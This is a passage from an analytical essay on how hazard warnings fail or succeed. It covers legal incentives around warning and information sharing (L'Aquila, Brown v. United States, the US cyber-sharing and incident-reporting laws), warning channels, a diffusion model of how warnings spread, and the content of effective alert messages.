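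Few people had a chance to challenge the projection. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle on 11 December 2018, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, told the House investigators that he was unfamiliar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". The FAA has refused to tell the committee which senior officials knew of the projection. FlightGlobal reported that the committee first made the projection public on 11 December 2019.

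In a later review for Congress, the National Academies of Sciences recommended 13 changes to the FAA's risk assessment method. The FAA would not discuss its December 2018 assessment of the 737 MAX with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### When self-interest prevents accidents

Operators already have strong reasons to avoid accidents. After Bhopal, institutional investors cut their stake in Union Carbide from 65% to 35%, and the company spent years selling its best divisions to fend off takeovers. A month after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots, probably sincerely, that the only thing worse than such a tragedy would be a second one.

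Self-interest usually leads a firm to find and fix the causes of accidents that are fairly frequent, hurt the firm itself and are small enough to survive. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk had left test data in a live system. It quickly changed that system and added a check to its procedures.

Knight applied even this lesson narrowly. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and ten months later one did. Rare disasters are even harder to learn from because a firm may never have one, while the savings from neglecting safety appear in its accounts every year. The Bhopal plant was losing about $4 million a year, and its managers cut maintenance and inspections to reduce the loss. They also had less reason to invest in the plant's safety if they expected it to have a new owner soon.

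There is also a limit to how much a firm can be made to pay. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government over the Bhopal gas leak for $470 million in 1989, less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people affected according to official figures. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its loss from the worst accidents will be smaller than the harm they cause.

A firm that wants to avoid an accident may still not want to learn that one is likely. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines would save on pilot training. Taking the 2012 simulator result seriously could have meant more training or a redesign. An engineer in that position can want the aircraft to be safe and still find it easy to believe that ordinary pilots will react faster than the test pilot did.

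### Laws that make operators disclose hazards

In 1985 a series of smaller gas leaks at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia showed Americans that they faced the problem too. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the following year. It requires firms to tell local planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store and in what quantities, so that towns can plan for accidents. If more than a set amount of a chemical escapes (10 pounds for methyl isocyanate), the operator must immediately notify local and state authorities and describe the health risks and the precautions to take. In a medical emergency, the firm must also tell doctors what the chemical is, even if its identity is a trade secret.

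These duties cover much of what residents and doctors in Bhopal lacked. The best-known evidence that the law works concerns its public inventory of toxic releases. For chemicals listed from the start, reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Firms may estimate their own releases, so part of the fall could reflect changes in how they estimate. The inventory also covers mostly routine pollution, so the fall is weak evidence that a plant will promptly report an emergency.

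In 2008, an explosion killed two workers at a West Virginia plant where Bayer stored methyl isocyanate. County emergency officials could not get the plant to tell them which chemicals were involved, and they still did not know when they advised residents to shelter. The county had a legal right to the information, but only the operator's staff had it that night.

### Reports from people inside

The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets individuals report hazards without going through their employers. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an approach instruction and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

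The FAA created a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the program has been run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes call the sender for details, remove anything that would identify the person and add many of the reports to a public database. They report urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them.

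Pilots who report their own violations also get limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences if they report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. It can still put the violation on record. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so.

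It is much harder to show how many accidents the reports have prevented. American flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, cockpit instruments and training have improved too. The reports are also a poor measure of how common a hazard is. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake that could lose them their licence than a mere nuisance, publicity brings in more reports, and NASA does not verify most of them. A hundred reports of a fault suggest that it is real, but a rise to two hundred may only reflect publicity.

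NASA also can't make anyone act on a report. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American captain used its reporting system to complain that the 737 MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." The complaint went into the database, and the 737 MAX kept flying for another four months.

Whistleblower protection is meant for employees whose employer wants them to keep quiet, like the two union representatives in Bhopal. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to report, although healthcare differs in other ways, and fraud leaves a paper trail that a corroding valve may not. The evidence that protection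 from dismissal works without a reward is weaker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends both whistleblower protection at AI companies and outside testing, so that the public doesn't depend only on what developers choose to disclose.

Timing limits what whistleblowers can do. "Numerous" whistleblowers gave the House committee information about the 737 MAX, but the committee began investigating only after the second crash. An employee who knew about the 2012 simulator test had six years to tell the FAA before the first crash, and legal protection might have made reporting it easier. At Knight, the warning period lasted 89 minutes, and no employee had noticed anything to report.

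## How the law discourages warning and the sharing of information

A person who sees a hazard may ask a lawyer before warning anyone. If she orders an evacuation and nothing happens, businesses that had to close may sue her employer. If she stays silent or tells people they are safe, and a disaster follows, the victims may sue, or prosecutors may even bring charges. If she works for a firm and shares what she knows with a competitor or the government, the firm may break antitrust or privacy law, or the information may become evidence in a later lawsuit against it.

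Legal penalties for false alarms, like blame for them, raise the amount of evidence an official wants before issuing a warning, and penalties for silence lower it. Silence usually brings liability only for people who had a duty to speak, which is why the investigation in Valencia covers the minister who headed the emergency response but not the regional president. A penalty for false reassurance doesn't necessarily lead to more warnings, because an official can avoid it by saying nothing in public.

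### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who had worked at a nearby physics laboratory, claimed he could predict a large one. Seismologists did not accept his method, and the authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm. On 30 March an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 damaged some buildings. The next day the National Commission for the Forecast and Prevention of Major Risks, an expert group that advises the Italian government, met in the city.

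The experts said there was no evidence that tremors like these could predict a large earthquake. This was correct, as *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* points out, but being unable to predict an earthquake does not make one less likely. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, went much further in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting, saying there was "no danger" and that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. But an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 releases about one two-thousandth as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3.

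An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck on 6 April and killed 309 people. *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (Physics Today, 2013) summarises the trial judge's reasoning that residents would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor, but many stayed inside because the commission had played down the danger. The commission's reassurance led them to give up a precaution whose only drawback was a bad night's sleep, and they would have been safer if it had said nothing.

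In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. He convicted them for giving the public "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory information" about the danger, according to The Conversation's *Scientists found guilty for L'Aquila earthquake deaths*. Billi agreed that nobody could have predicted the earthquake and wrote that "'Science' is not being put on trial" (UPI, 2013). Many people still believe that he convicted the seven for failing to predict it, and more than 5,000 scientists signed a letter protesting against the case on those grounds. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, which examines the almost 1,000 pages of his reasoning, also rejects that account.

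That account is also out of date. In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, according to Physics World. They cleared him over 16 of the deaths but not over 13 others, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports, probably because they thought his words had demonstrably changed only some victims' behaviour. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the national geophysics institute. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports, so the only defendant punished was the official who had told the public not to worry.

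The commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest the day after the 2012 verdict. Evidence of a lasting change in official practice is harder to find. The final ruling gives officials a good reason to state uncertainty plainly and to keep scientific advice separate from public reassurance. But the six scientists stood convicted for two years before the appeal, and an adviser who remembers that may prefer to say less. Italian authorities had also threatened Giuliani with legal action for raising an alarm, so an expert could reasonably have concluded that saying nothing was safest.

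### *Brown v. United States*

American weather forecasters have little reason to fear such a case. At noon on 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Cape Cod for Georges Bank, a fishing ground far out in the Atlantic. The forecast was for good weather. By 11:00 the next morning, the forecast had changed to winds of 40 to 50 knots and seas of 15 to 25 feet, but the *Sea Fever* was already in winds of more than 70 knots and seas of 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank, killing three of her crew, and a wave swept a fourth man off the *Sea Fever*.

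A government weather buoy on Georges Bank had been sending erratic wind readings since September, apparently after a ship hit it. The national forecasting centre stopped passing these readings to the local forecasters. One replacement buoy broke loose and would not be ready until January, and a temporary substitute drifted away and was lost. Nobody tried again to repair the original. The government did not tell fishermen that its forecasters were working without the buoy's wind data.

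The dead men's families sued for $3.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths Prompt Suit*. The trial judge found that the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts and so had to keep the system working. He awarded $1.25 million, according to WeatherWise. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award in *Brown v. United States* (1986).

Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over "discretionary" functions, which are choices the law leaves to an agency's judgement. The immunity applies even if the agency chose badly. The First Circuit held that running a weather service consists of such choices, including how many buoys to buy and how much to spend on them.

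The families relied on a 1955 case in which the Supreme Court held the government responsible for a lighthouse that had gone dark. The government had no duty to provide the lighthouse, but it had advertised the light and so misled sailors who trusted it. The First Circuit found that the government had not misled the fishermen in *Brown* this way, because nobody had told them that the buoy was supplying wind data. The families also argued that the government should have announced that the data was missing. The judges replied that whether to announce it was another discretionary choice, and that keeping quiet about how the forecasting system worked was reasonable.

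The court's best argument is that agencies might withdraw a useful warning service if they had to pay for the harm it failed to prevent. Suppose a buoy costs $200,000 a year, prevents $1 million of harm and leaves $500,000 of further harm that a court might blame on its shortcomings. The public gains $800,000 a year from the buoy. But an agency that had to pay for the remaining harm would spend $700,000 a year, all of which it could save by removing the buoy. The judges feared this response from an official who needed three buoys and could afford only one.

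Immunity also weakens an agency's incentive to repair a broken buoy. If a $50,000 repair would prevent $300,000 of harm, an immune agency would have to pay for the repair but not for the harm. It may still make the repair because its staff care about sailors or because Congress might ask questions, but it has no financial reason to hurry.

*Brown* is weak evidence that immunity leads to neglect. The loss of two other buoys was partly bad luck, and the appeals judges doubted that the government had acted unreasonably. The government also argued that the faulty buoy was not malfunctioning at the time and so had not caused the missed forecast. Still, the immunity extends beyond buoys. The Department of Justice's brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling that applied it to a failure to warn swimmers of riptides.

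A narrower duty, to announce when an instrument stops working, could preserve most of the benefit while leaving the government free to decide how many instruments to run. This would extend the lighthouse rule at little cost. Such a duty might not have saved the two crews, who left port on a good forecast, but it would have let fishermen complain about the buoy in September.

### Why firms keep information to themselves

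Private firms don't have this immunity, and they may have a lot to lose by sharing information about cyberattacks. Attackers often use the same method against many targets, so the first victim's technical records could be used to warn the others. But the victim's lawyers can have several reasons to advise against sharing them.

A firm that has been attacked may have legal reasons not to share its records of the attack. The records may contain admissions, such as an engineer's note that the firm had postponed a security update, which would help any customer who sued over stolen data. They may also include customers' names and messages, which privacy law protects. Explaining how the attacker got in can reveal trade secrets about how the firm's systems work, and a rival might obtain these through a public-records request if the firm had given them to the government. Regular exchanges between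 competitors can also raise antitrust problems, because cartels work through regular exchanges too.

Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court, but the client can lose the protection by sharing them with outsiders. Firms therefore have a reason to put lawyers in charge of investigating an attack. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq advises companies to involve lawyers from the start, so that the assessment forms part of "a privileged internal investigation". Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) recommends that an outside lawyer direct even practice exercises. This advice is sound for the client, but it means that the people who understand the attack may need a lawyer's approval before they warn anyone else.

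### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). One such sign might be the internet address of a server that attackers use. Sharing is voluntary, and the law does not protect a company from liability for the poor security that let the attacker in.

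At the start of December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that it then lapsed twice, during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026. Congress has since extended it through temporary spending bills. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk, 2026). *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December senators were still negotiating a package that might include that bill.

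The Act has support from both parties, and the obstacles to extending it have little to do with how well it works. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long extension without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has the same initials.

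The lapses in the Act's legal protection provide a rough test of whether that protection matters. If companies shared information only because they were protected, sharing should have fallen during the lapses. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. A coalition of 35 business associations claims that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides, but it was lobbying for the Act's extension.

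Daniel's impression is only modest evidence against the Act. He mostly sees companies that have already decided to share, the lapses were short, and one Senate bill would have restored the protection retroactively. The test therefore suggests that established habits of sharing can survive a brief gap, but it is little evidence of what would happen if Congress abolished the protection for good.

Legal protection might also achieve less than its supporters expect because the firm that shares a warning may not benefit from it. Suppose that sharing a warning would save other firms $1 million but expose the sender to a 1% chance of a $5 million lawsuit. That expected cost of $50,000 may be enough to keep the sender quiet. Legal protection removes this cost, but the sender still gains none of the $1 million. It needs some other reason to share, such as receiving useful warnings from other members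 of the group.

### The 2022 reporting law

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires organisations in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA could then compare the reports, identify a wider campaign and warn other likely targets. But the duty does not begin until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. The dates below come mainly from Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

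| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Act becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a draft rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
| February–April 2026 | A funding lapse stops CISA's planned public meetings |
| May 2026 | CISA misses its new target |
| June 2026 | CISA holds the meetings |
| September 2026 | CISA misses another target |
| 1 October 2026 | It sends the final rule to the White House for review |
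| 11 November 2026 | The review is still under way |

National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, more than four and a half years after Congress imposed the 72-hour reporting duty.

Much of the delay came from a dispute over who should report incidents and what they should report. The draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and drew about 300 comments, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026). Companies objected to the cost, to reporting the same incident to several agencies and to disclosing sensitive details. Some also warned that the rule would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

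Companies have an interest in reporting less, but the last objection is a good one. CISA could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones, just as Knight Capital's staff missed 97 emails in an hour and a half. The agency has also lost staff, which the law firm writing on Mondaq lists among the causes of the delay.

CISA cancelled the meetings it had planned for March and April 2026 because its parent department had no appropriations from 14 February to 30 April, according to the Federal Register's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2026). The new meetings ended 11 weeks after the original ones would have. By November the rule was 13 months late, so the postponed meetings account for only part of the delay. CISA had already missed its legal deadline before the funding lapse began, and it chose to hold another round of consultation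 almost two years after publishing the draft.

Even a report filed within 72 hours will often arrive too late to warn anyone of a fast attack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled companies in several countries within hours. Reports within 72 hours are more useful against attackers who move through an industry over weeks. The 72-hour period also starts only when the firm "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, so a cautious legal department can delay the report by debating whether the firm has met that standard.

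### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. The arrangements above differ mainly in whether they protect the message or the conduct that the message concerns:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for federal weather forecasting | The forecast, and choices about equipment and spending | Liability for false statements about a navigation aid, as in the lighthouse case |
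| 2015 information-sharing law | The act of sharing threat information | Liability for the security failure |
| 2022 reporting law | The report, which the public cannot request and regulators cannot use as evidence in enforcement | The incident itself, and evidence obtained by subpoena |

Protecting a report from being used against the company that files it usually takes little away from plaintiffs and investigators. Under the 2022 law, they can still sue the company over the attack or demand its internal records. They lose only the use of the report, which might not exist without the protection. But this narrow protection can do only so much to encourage candour. Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, points out that it does not cover the attack itself, so a firm that expects trouble over the attack may still write its report as vaguely as the rule allows.

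Protecting the conduct removes more of the fear, but it can leave victims with nothing. The *Brown* families lost their compensation even though the appeals court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the government had been careless. This protection can also remove a source of information, because lawsuits and trials force organisations to produce documents and answer questions. The trial in L'Aquila increased public scrutiny of how officials came to reassure the city.

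The best evidence that legal protection makes people more willing to report hazards comes from NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots risk their own licences, so immunity removes a large personal risk. But most of the legal costs of a cyberattack fall on the company, and the engineer who could send the warning may never benefit from the protection. Experience with the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 suggests that legal protection has a smaller effect in cybersecurity, or at least a slower one.

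There is a fairly strong case for protecting honest warnings and prompt reports, but a weak one for protecting neglect. The law could protect reports only if firms file them by a deadline, which would give their lawyers a reason to hurry. It is harder to decide which reassurances to protect, because officials sometimes need to tell people that a rumour is false. A rule could protect an official who accurately passes on expert advice, including its uncertainty, but not one who tells people there is no danger when the experts have not said so. Where immunity still seems necessary, as it may for weather forecasting, a public fund could compensate victims, so that courts would not have to decide how much forecasting equipment, such as buoys, the government should own.

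## How a warning reaches people and leads them to act

Even when an official has the authority to warn and faces no legal risk, the warning has to reach people and persuade them to move. In the time budget for the town below the dam, these two steps took 65 minutes, compared with 45 for assessing the danger and deciding to warn.

### Channels

EENA (2019), a guide from the European Emergency Number Association, covers sirens, television, landlines, social media and several ways of reaching mobile phones. A town needs more than one channel because, as EENA notes elsewhere, no single channel reaches everyone.

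A siren can wake people and reach those without phones. *A Tool for the Simulation of Alert Message Propagation* (Hellriegel and Klafft, 2014) puts the typical range at 600 to 1,000 metres, so a town of 20 square kilometres would need at least 18 sirens at the shorter range or 7 at the longer. People can't tell from the sound what is wrong, and its meaning varies from place to place. After the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, NIST, the US standards institute, found no widely accepted rules for using sirens. Towns had different practices for tests and all-clear signals, which left residents confused and distrustful. Mileti (2009) says that people ignore sirens, especially ones that sound often for tests.

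Radio and television can explain a danger at length and repeat the explanation. In the United States, the Emergency Alert System sends warnings over broadcast, cable and satellite services, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). But these warnings reach only people who are watching or listening, and most people aren't, even at peak hours. Those who are may be tuned to a different station. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language station broadcast warnings, but the residents usually listened to Spanish-language stations.

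An opt-in app can send a detailed message to a phone, but only if the owner has installed it. Hellriegel and Klafft estimate the share of people a channel informs directly by multiplying four shares: the people it could reach at best, those who have registered, those who would pay attention to an alert, and those who would notice it. Suppose an app could reach 80% of a town, 20% of those people have installed it, 90% of users would take an alert seriously, and 30% would wake up for one at night. The app would then inform about 4% of the town at night. If nobody had to register, it would inform 22%, and if the tone were also loud enough to wake 90% of people, it would inform 65%.

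Cell broadcast sends one message from phone masts to every compatible phone in range, without needing anyone's number, and can make the phone sound a loud, distinctive noise. It also works when the network is too busy for calls. But it doesn't reach phones that are switched off or have no signal, the text is short, and the sender can't tell who has read it. It can also alert people who are in no danger. The American alert gateway reduces this problem by letting officials draw the outline of the area at risk, as the National Academies describe.

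Public warning channels are useless if the organisation that detects the hazard can't reach the one that issues the warning. Mileti and Peek (2000) point out that experts do not consider ordinary telephones and radios very reliable for calls from a nuclear plant to local officials. A dedicated line solves only the technical part of the problem, because someone also has to answer it.

On 26 December 2004, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected a huge earthquake off Sumatra within minutes. It was responsible for warning countries around the Pacific and had no list of officials to call around the Indian Ocean. The tsunami took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, where it killed tens of thousands of people. A contact list alone would not have saved most of them, because the centre at first badly underestimated the earthquake and officials would still have needed a way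 to clear the beaches. After the disaster, governments invested heavily in international tsunami warnings, which Reichstein and colleagues credit with saving many lives since.

### How a warning spreads

People hear of a danger from officials and from one another. Rogers, Watson and colleagues (1990), in *Evaluating Protective Actions for Chemical Agent Emergencies*, put both processes into one equation. They were helping the US Army plan for accidents during the destruction of its chemical weapons, when a cloud of nerve agent might reach nearby homes within minutes. Their equation gives the speed at which a warning spreads:

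**dn/dt = k[a₁(N − n)] + (1 − k)[a₂n(N − n)]**

- n is the share of the population that has received the warning so far, and dn/dt is how fast that share is growing.
- N is the share that needs the warning, which is 1 if everyone does.
- k is the share of people who understand the official alert as soon as they hear it.
- a₁ measures how efficiently the official channel reaches people who have not yet heard.
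- a₂ measures how efficiently people pass the warning on.

The first term describes the official broadcast. It is largest at the start, when nobody knows, and shrinks as fewer people are left to tell. The second describes word of mouth, which needs both people who know (n) and people who don't (N − n). It therefore starts at zero, grows as more people can pass on the news, and shrinks once most have heard. When most people hear by word of mouth, a graph of n over time is S-shaped.

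Automatic phone calls give people instructions directly, so k and a₁ are high. Sirens have lower values for both, because many people miss the sound or don't know what it means. But sirens make people look for an explanation, and people who are looking for information listen when it comes, so their a₂ is higher. In the example below, time is in minutes, everyone needs the warning, and the values are invented but follow this pattern.

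| Channel | k | a₁ | a₂ | Warned after 15 minutes | Warned after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic phone calls | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 76% | 94% |
| Sirens | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 51% | 90% |

To get these percentages, let p = ka₁ and q = (1 − k)a₂. If nobody knows at the start, the solution is:

**n(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))**

For the sirens, p is 0.02 and q is 0.12. The warning spreads fastest after about 13 minutes, when around 42% of the town knows. With phone calls, it spreads fastest in the first minute.

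Suppose 10,000 people live below a dam, the water arrives 45 minutes after the warning goes out, and each household needs 30 minutes to leave. Only people who hear the warning within 15 minutes will get out in time, so phone calls would save about 2,500 more people than sirens. If the water took an hour to arrive, phone calls would save only about 400 more. A slow channel can therefore be enough for a town that usually has hours of warning, but a town beside a chemical plant needs a faster one.

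Sirens also depend much more than phone calls on neighbours passing the warning on. Without that, the sirens in the example would reach only 26% of the town after 15 minutes and 45% after 30, while the phone calls would still reach 74% and 93%. At three in the morning, few people are awake to talk to one another, so the sirens' reach is likely to be closer to 26% and 45%.

Rogers and colleagues found that sirens combined with either automatic calls or tone-alert radios (receivers that switch themselves on for a warning) reached the most people within 15 minutes. Calls or radios alone did slightly worse, sirens alone did somewhat worse than those, and broadcast media were the slowest. *Diffusion of emergency warning*, a related analysis, concludes that a single system is adequate when people have up to an hour, and that automatic calls do about as well with 30 minutes. It recommends a combination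 for very fast or very close hazards. *Public alert and warning systems for chemical plant emergencies*, which assessed American plants in the late 1980s, judged that their systems would cope with slow emergencies but would be too late for a rapid release.

The ranking depends partly on judgement, because Rogers and colleagues set limits on how many people each system could warn in half an hour and had only a few real emergencies to check those limits against. It is also dated, because they assumed that most people answer a ringing telephone, which is less true now that many calls are unwanted. A cell broadcast would probably resemble their telephone system more than their sirens, since it delivers instructions along with the alert sound.

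Some people never pass a warning on. They may be busy packing, have no way of contacting anyone, or doubt that the warning is true. Koll, Lindell and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency Warning Dissemination in a Multiplex Social Network*, simulated these "dead ends" in two coastal towns in Oregon, with residents connected by phone, conversation and social media. Most of the network eventually heard the warning once the chance of passing it on exceeded a threshold of between about 1% and 5%. The threshold was lower when officials reached more people at the start. This is encouraging, but the warning may still spread too slowly if a tsunami arrives in 20 minutes.

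### What people do after they hear

People seldom act as soon as they hear a warning. They first ring a relative, turn on the television or check whether the neighbours are leaving. Researchers call this "milling". The National Academies list it, along with the wish to reunite with family, among the factors that affect how soon people start to protect themselves.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) uses research on many kinds of disaster to explain the delay. A woman who lives near the river below the dam may see the water rising, notice neighbours loading their cars, or get a message on her phone. These can help her only if she receives the information, pays attention to it and understands it. She then judges how much danger she is in, what she could do about it, and whether the people advising her are competent and honest. Finally she decides what to do, though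 she may not be able to do it if, for example, she has no car.

If she is unsure about anything along the way, she will probably look for more information before going further. If the message leaves out where the water will go, she has to find out for herself. Lindell and Perry warn that this can become a cycle of searching and thinking that lasts until it is too late to leave. But her search also helps other people, because when she rings her sister to ask whether the dam is really failing, her sister hears about it too. This is part of what a₂ measures in the diffusion equation.

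Not everyone goes through all of these stages. People may leave at once, without an explanation, if the warning comes from a source that they trust completely or that can compel them. Because the model allows people to skip or repeat stages, almost any behaviour can fit it. It is therefore more useful as a checklist for people who write warnings than for predicting how many residents will leave.

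The model helps explain why some technological hazards are difficult to warn about. People can usually see a flood or hear a tornado, but they cannot sense radiation or some toxic chemicals. When residents look out of the window and see nothing wrong, the warning seems false. They can check it only with other people, so the authorities need to repeat it through several sources that agree.

### What the message should contain

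Research on warnings has found five contents that help people act. A message for the town below the dam could cover them like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | This is the county sheriff. |
| Hazard | The dam is failing, and fast, deep water will flood the lower town. |
| Place | Everyone between the river and First Street is in danger. |
| Time | The water could arrive by 12:45. |
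| Guidance | Walk up to the school now. |

The message is only 40 words long, and each part gives residents information they would otherwise lose time looking for. Rogers and colleagues add that people respond better when the source is credible, the message is clear, accurate and consistent, and officials repeat it. They also cite the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in 1958 that a warning should frighten people enough to take the danger seriously while telling them how to escape it.

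Specialist language can make an otherwise complete message hard to understand. Lindell and Perry give the examples of "oxidizer" for a chemical and "millirem" for a dose of radiation, terms that many people at risk won't understand. *Identifying societal challenges in flood early warning systems* found that flood warnings were often incomplete, too technical or in the wrong language.

Three train derailments involving chemicals suggest that people respond faster when they are told simply where the danger is and what to do. In Confluence, Pennsylvania, the authorities told all 986 residents to leave, and people left soon after they heard. Responses were slower in Pittsburgh, where about 22,000 people evacuated, and in Mississauga, Ontario, where about 250,000 did. Officials in both cities warned people in stages and had to explain which zones were in danger. Rogers and colleagues think this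 complexity explains much of the difference, but Confluence is also a small town where news spreads quickly, and its residents had heard about the Pittsburgh evacuation.

The rain forecast before the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley was accurate, but residents could not tell from the amount of rain whether to expect wet cellars or flooded bedrooms. Reichstein and colleagues note that similar weather had hit north-eastern Germany a few weeks earlier and done almost no damage, because the land there is flatter and its sandy soil absorbs water faster. Forecasting the flood would have been harder than forecasting the rain, and even the models of water flow partly failed because they did not account for the debris that the river carried.

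Germany had no cell broadcast in 2021, so residents got official alerts on their phones only if they had installed an app. Cell broadcast would have reached more of them, but a faster message about heavy rain would still not have told them to leave the valley floor. Reichstein and colleagues cite early studies which found that warnings about a hazard's likely impact also made little difference, because they still did not tell people what to do.

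### Panic, and how to correct a false alert

Lindell and Perry conclude that panic rarely occurs in disasters, though many officials fear that a warning will cause it. People usually weigh what they know and choose a response. When they choose badly, it is more often because they lack information, as residents did at Bhopal, than because they cannot think clearly.

Much of the evidence that people rarely panic comes from survivors' own accounts, which may understate panic because few people like to remember themselves as irrational. Panic does sometimes happen, and a crowd at a blocked exit can be deadly. But vague or late warnings increase that danger because people learn of the hazard when they have little time left to escape. Fear of panic is therefore a reason to send clearer warnings earlier.

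A false alarm in Hawaii in January 2018 tested how people react to a frightening message. At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, a state employee who had mistaken a drill for a real attack sent phones across the islands an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek immediate shelter and said that it was not a drill. Running for cover was a reasonable response to that message, even though video of students running across a university campus looked like panic.

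The state did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff had cancelled the alert within about five minutes, which stopped it from going to more phones but did not correct it for people who had already received it. They had no correction ready to send and were unsure whether they needed federal permission. The National Academies describe how the federal gateway for these alerts supports templates, updates and cancellations, so the technology wasn't the obstacle. Staff needed a correction written in advance and a prior decision about who could send it. A correction also takes time to spread, so people who had put their phones away to look after their children would have heard it even later.

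### When the receiver is an institution

Organisations, like households, can miss a warning. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found secret access keys belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in a public code repository. The keys were for the agency's accounts on a cloud service for government data. Nine notification emails went unanswered, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). CISA learned of the leak on 15 May, when a journalist who had heard about it from Valadon asked for comment.

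Valadon's warning failed despite its detail and his efforts to deliver it, because CISA had not made clear where to send warnings about its own systems. He tried a contractor and CISA's platform for reporting security flaws, but the platform was only for flaws that affected other organisations. The agency, whose job includes collecting warnings from the rest of the country, later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Knight Capital's unread error emails were a similar failure.

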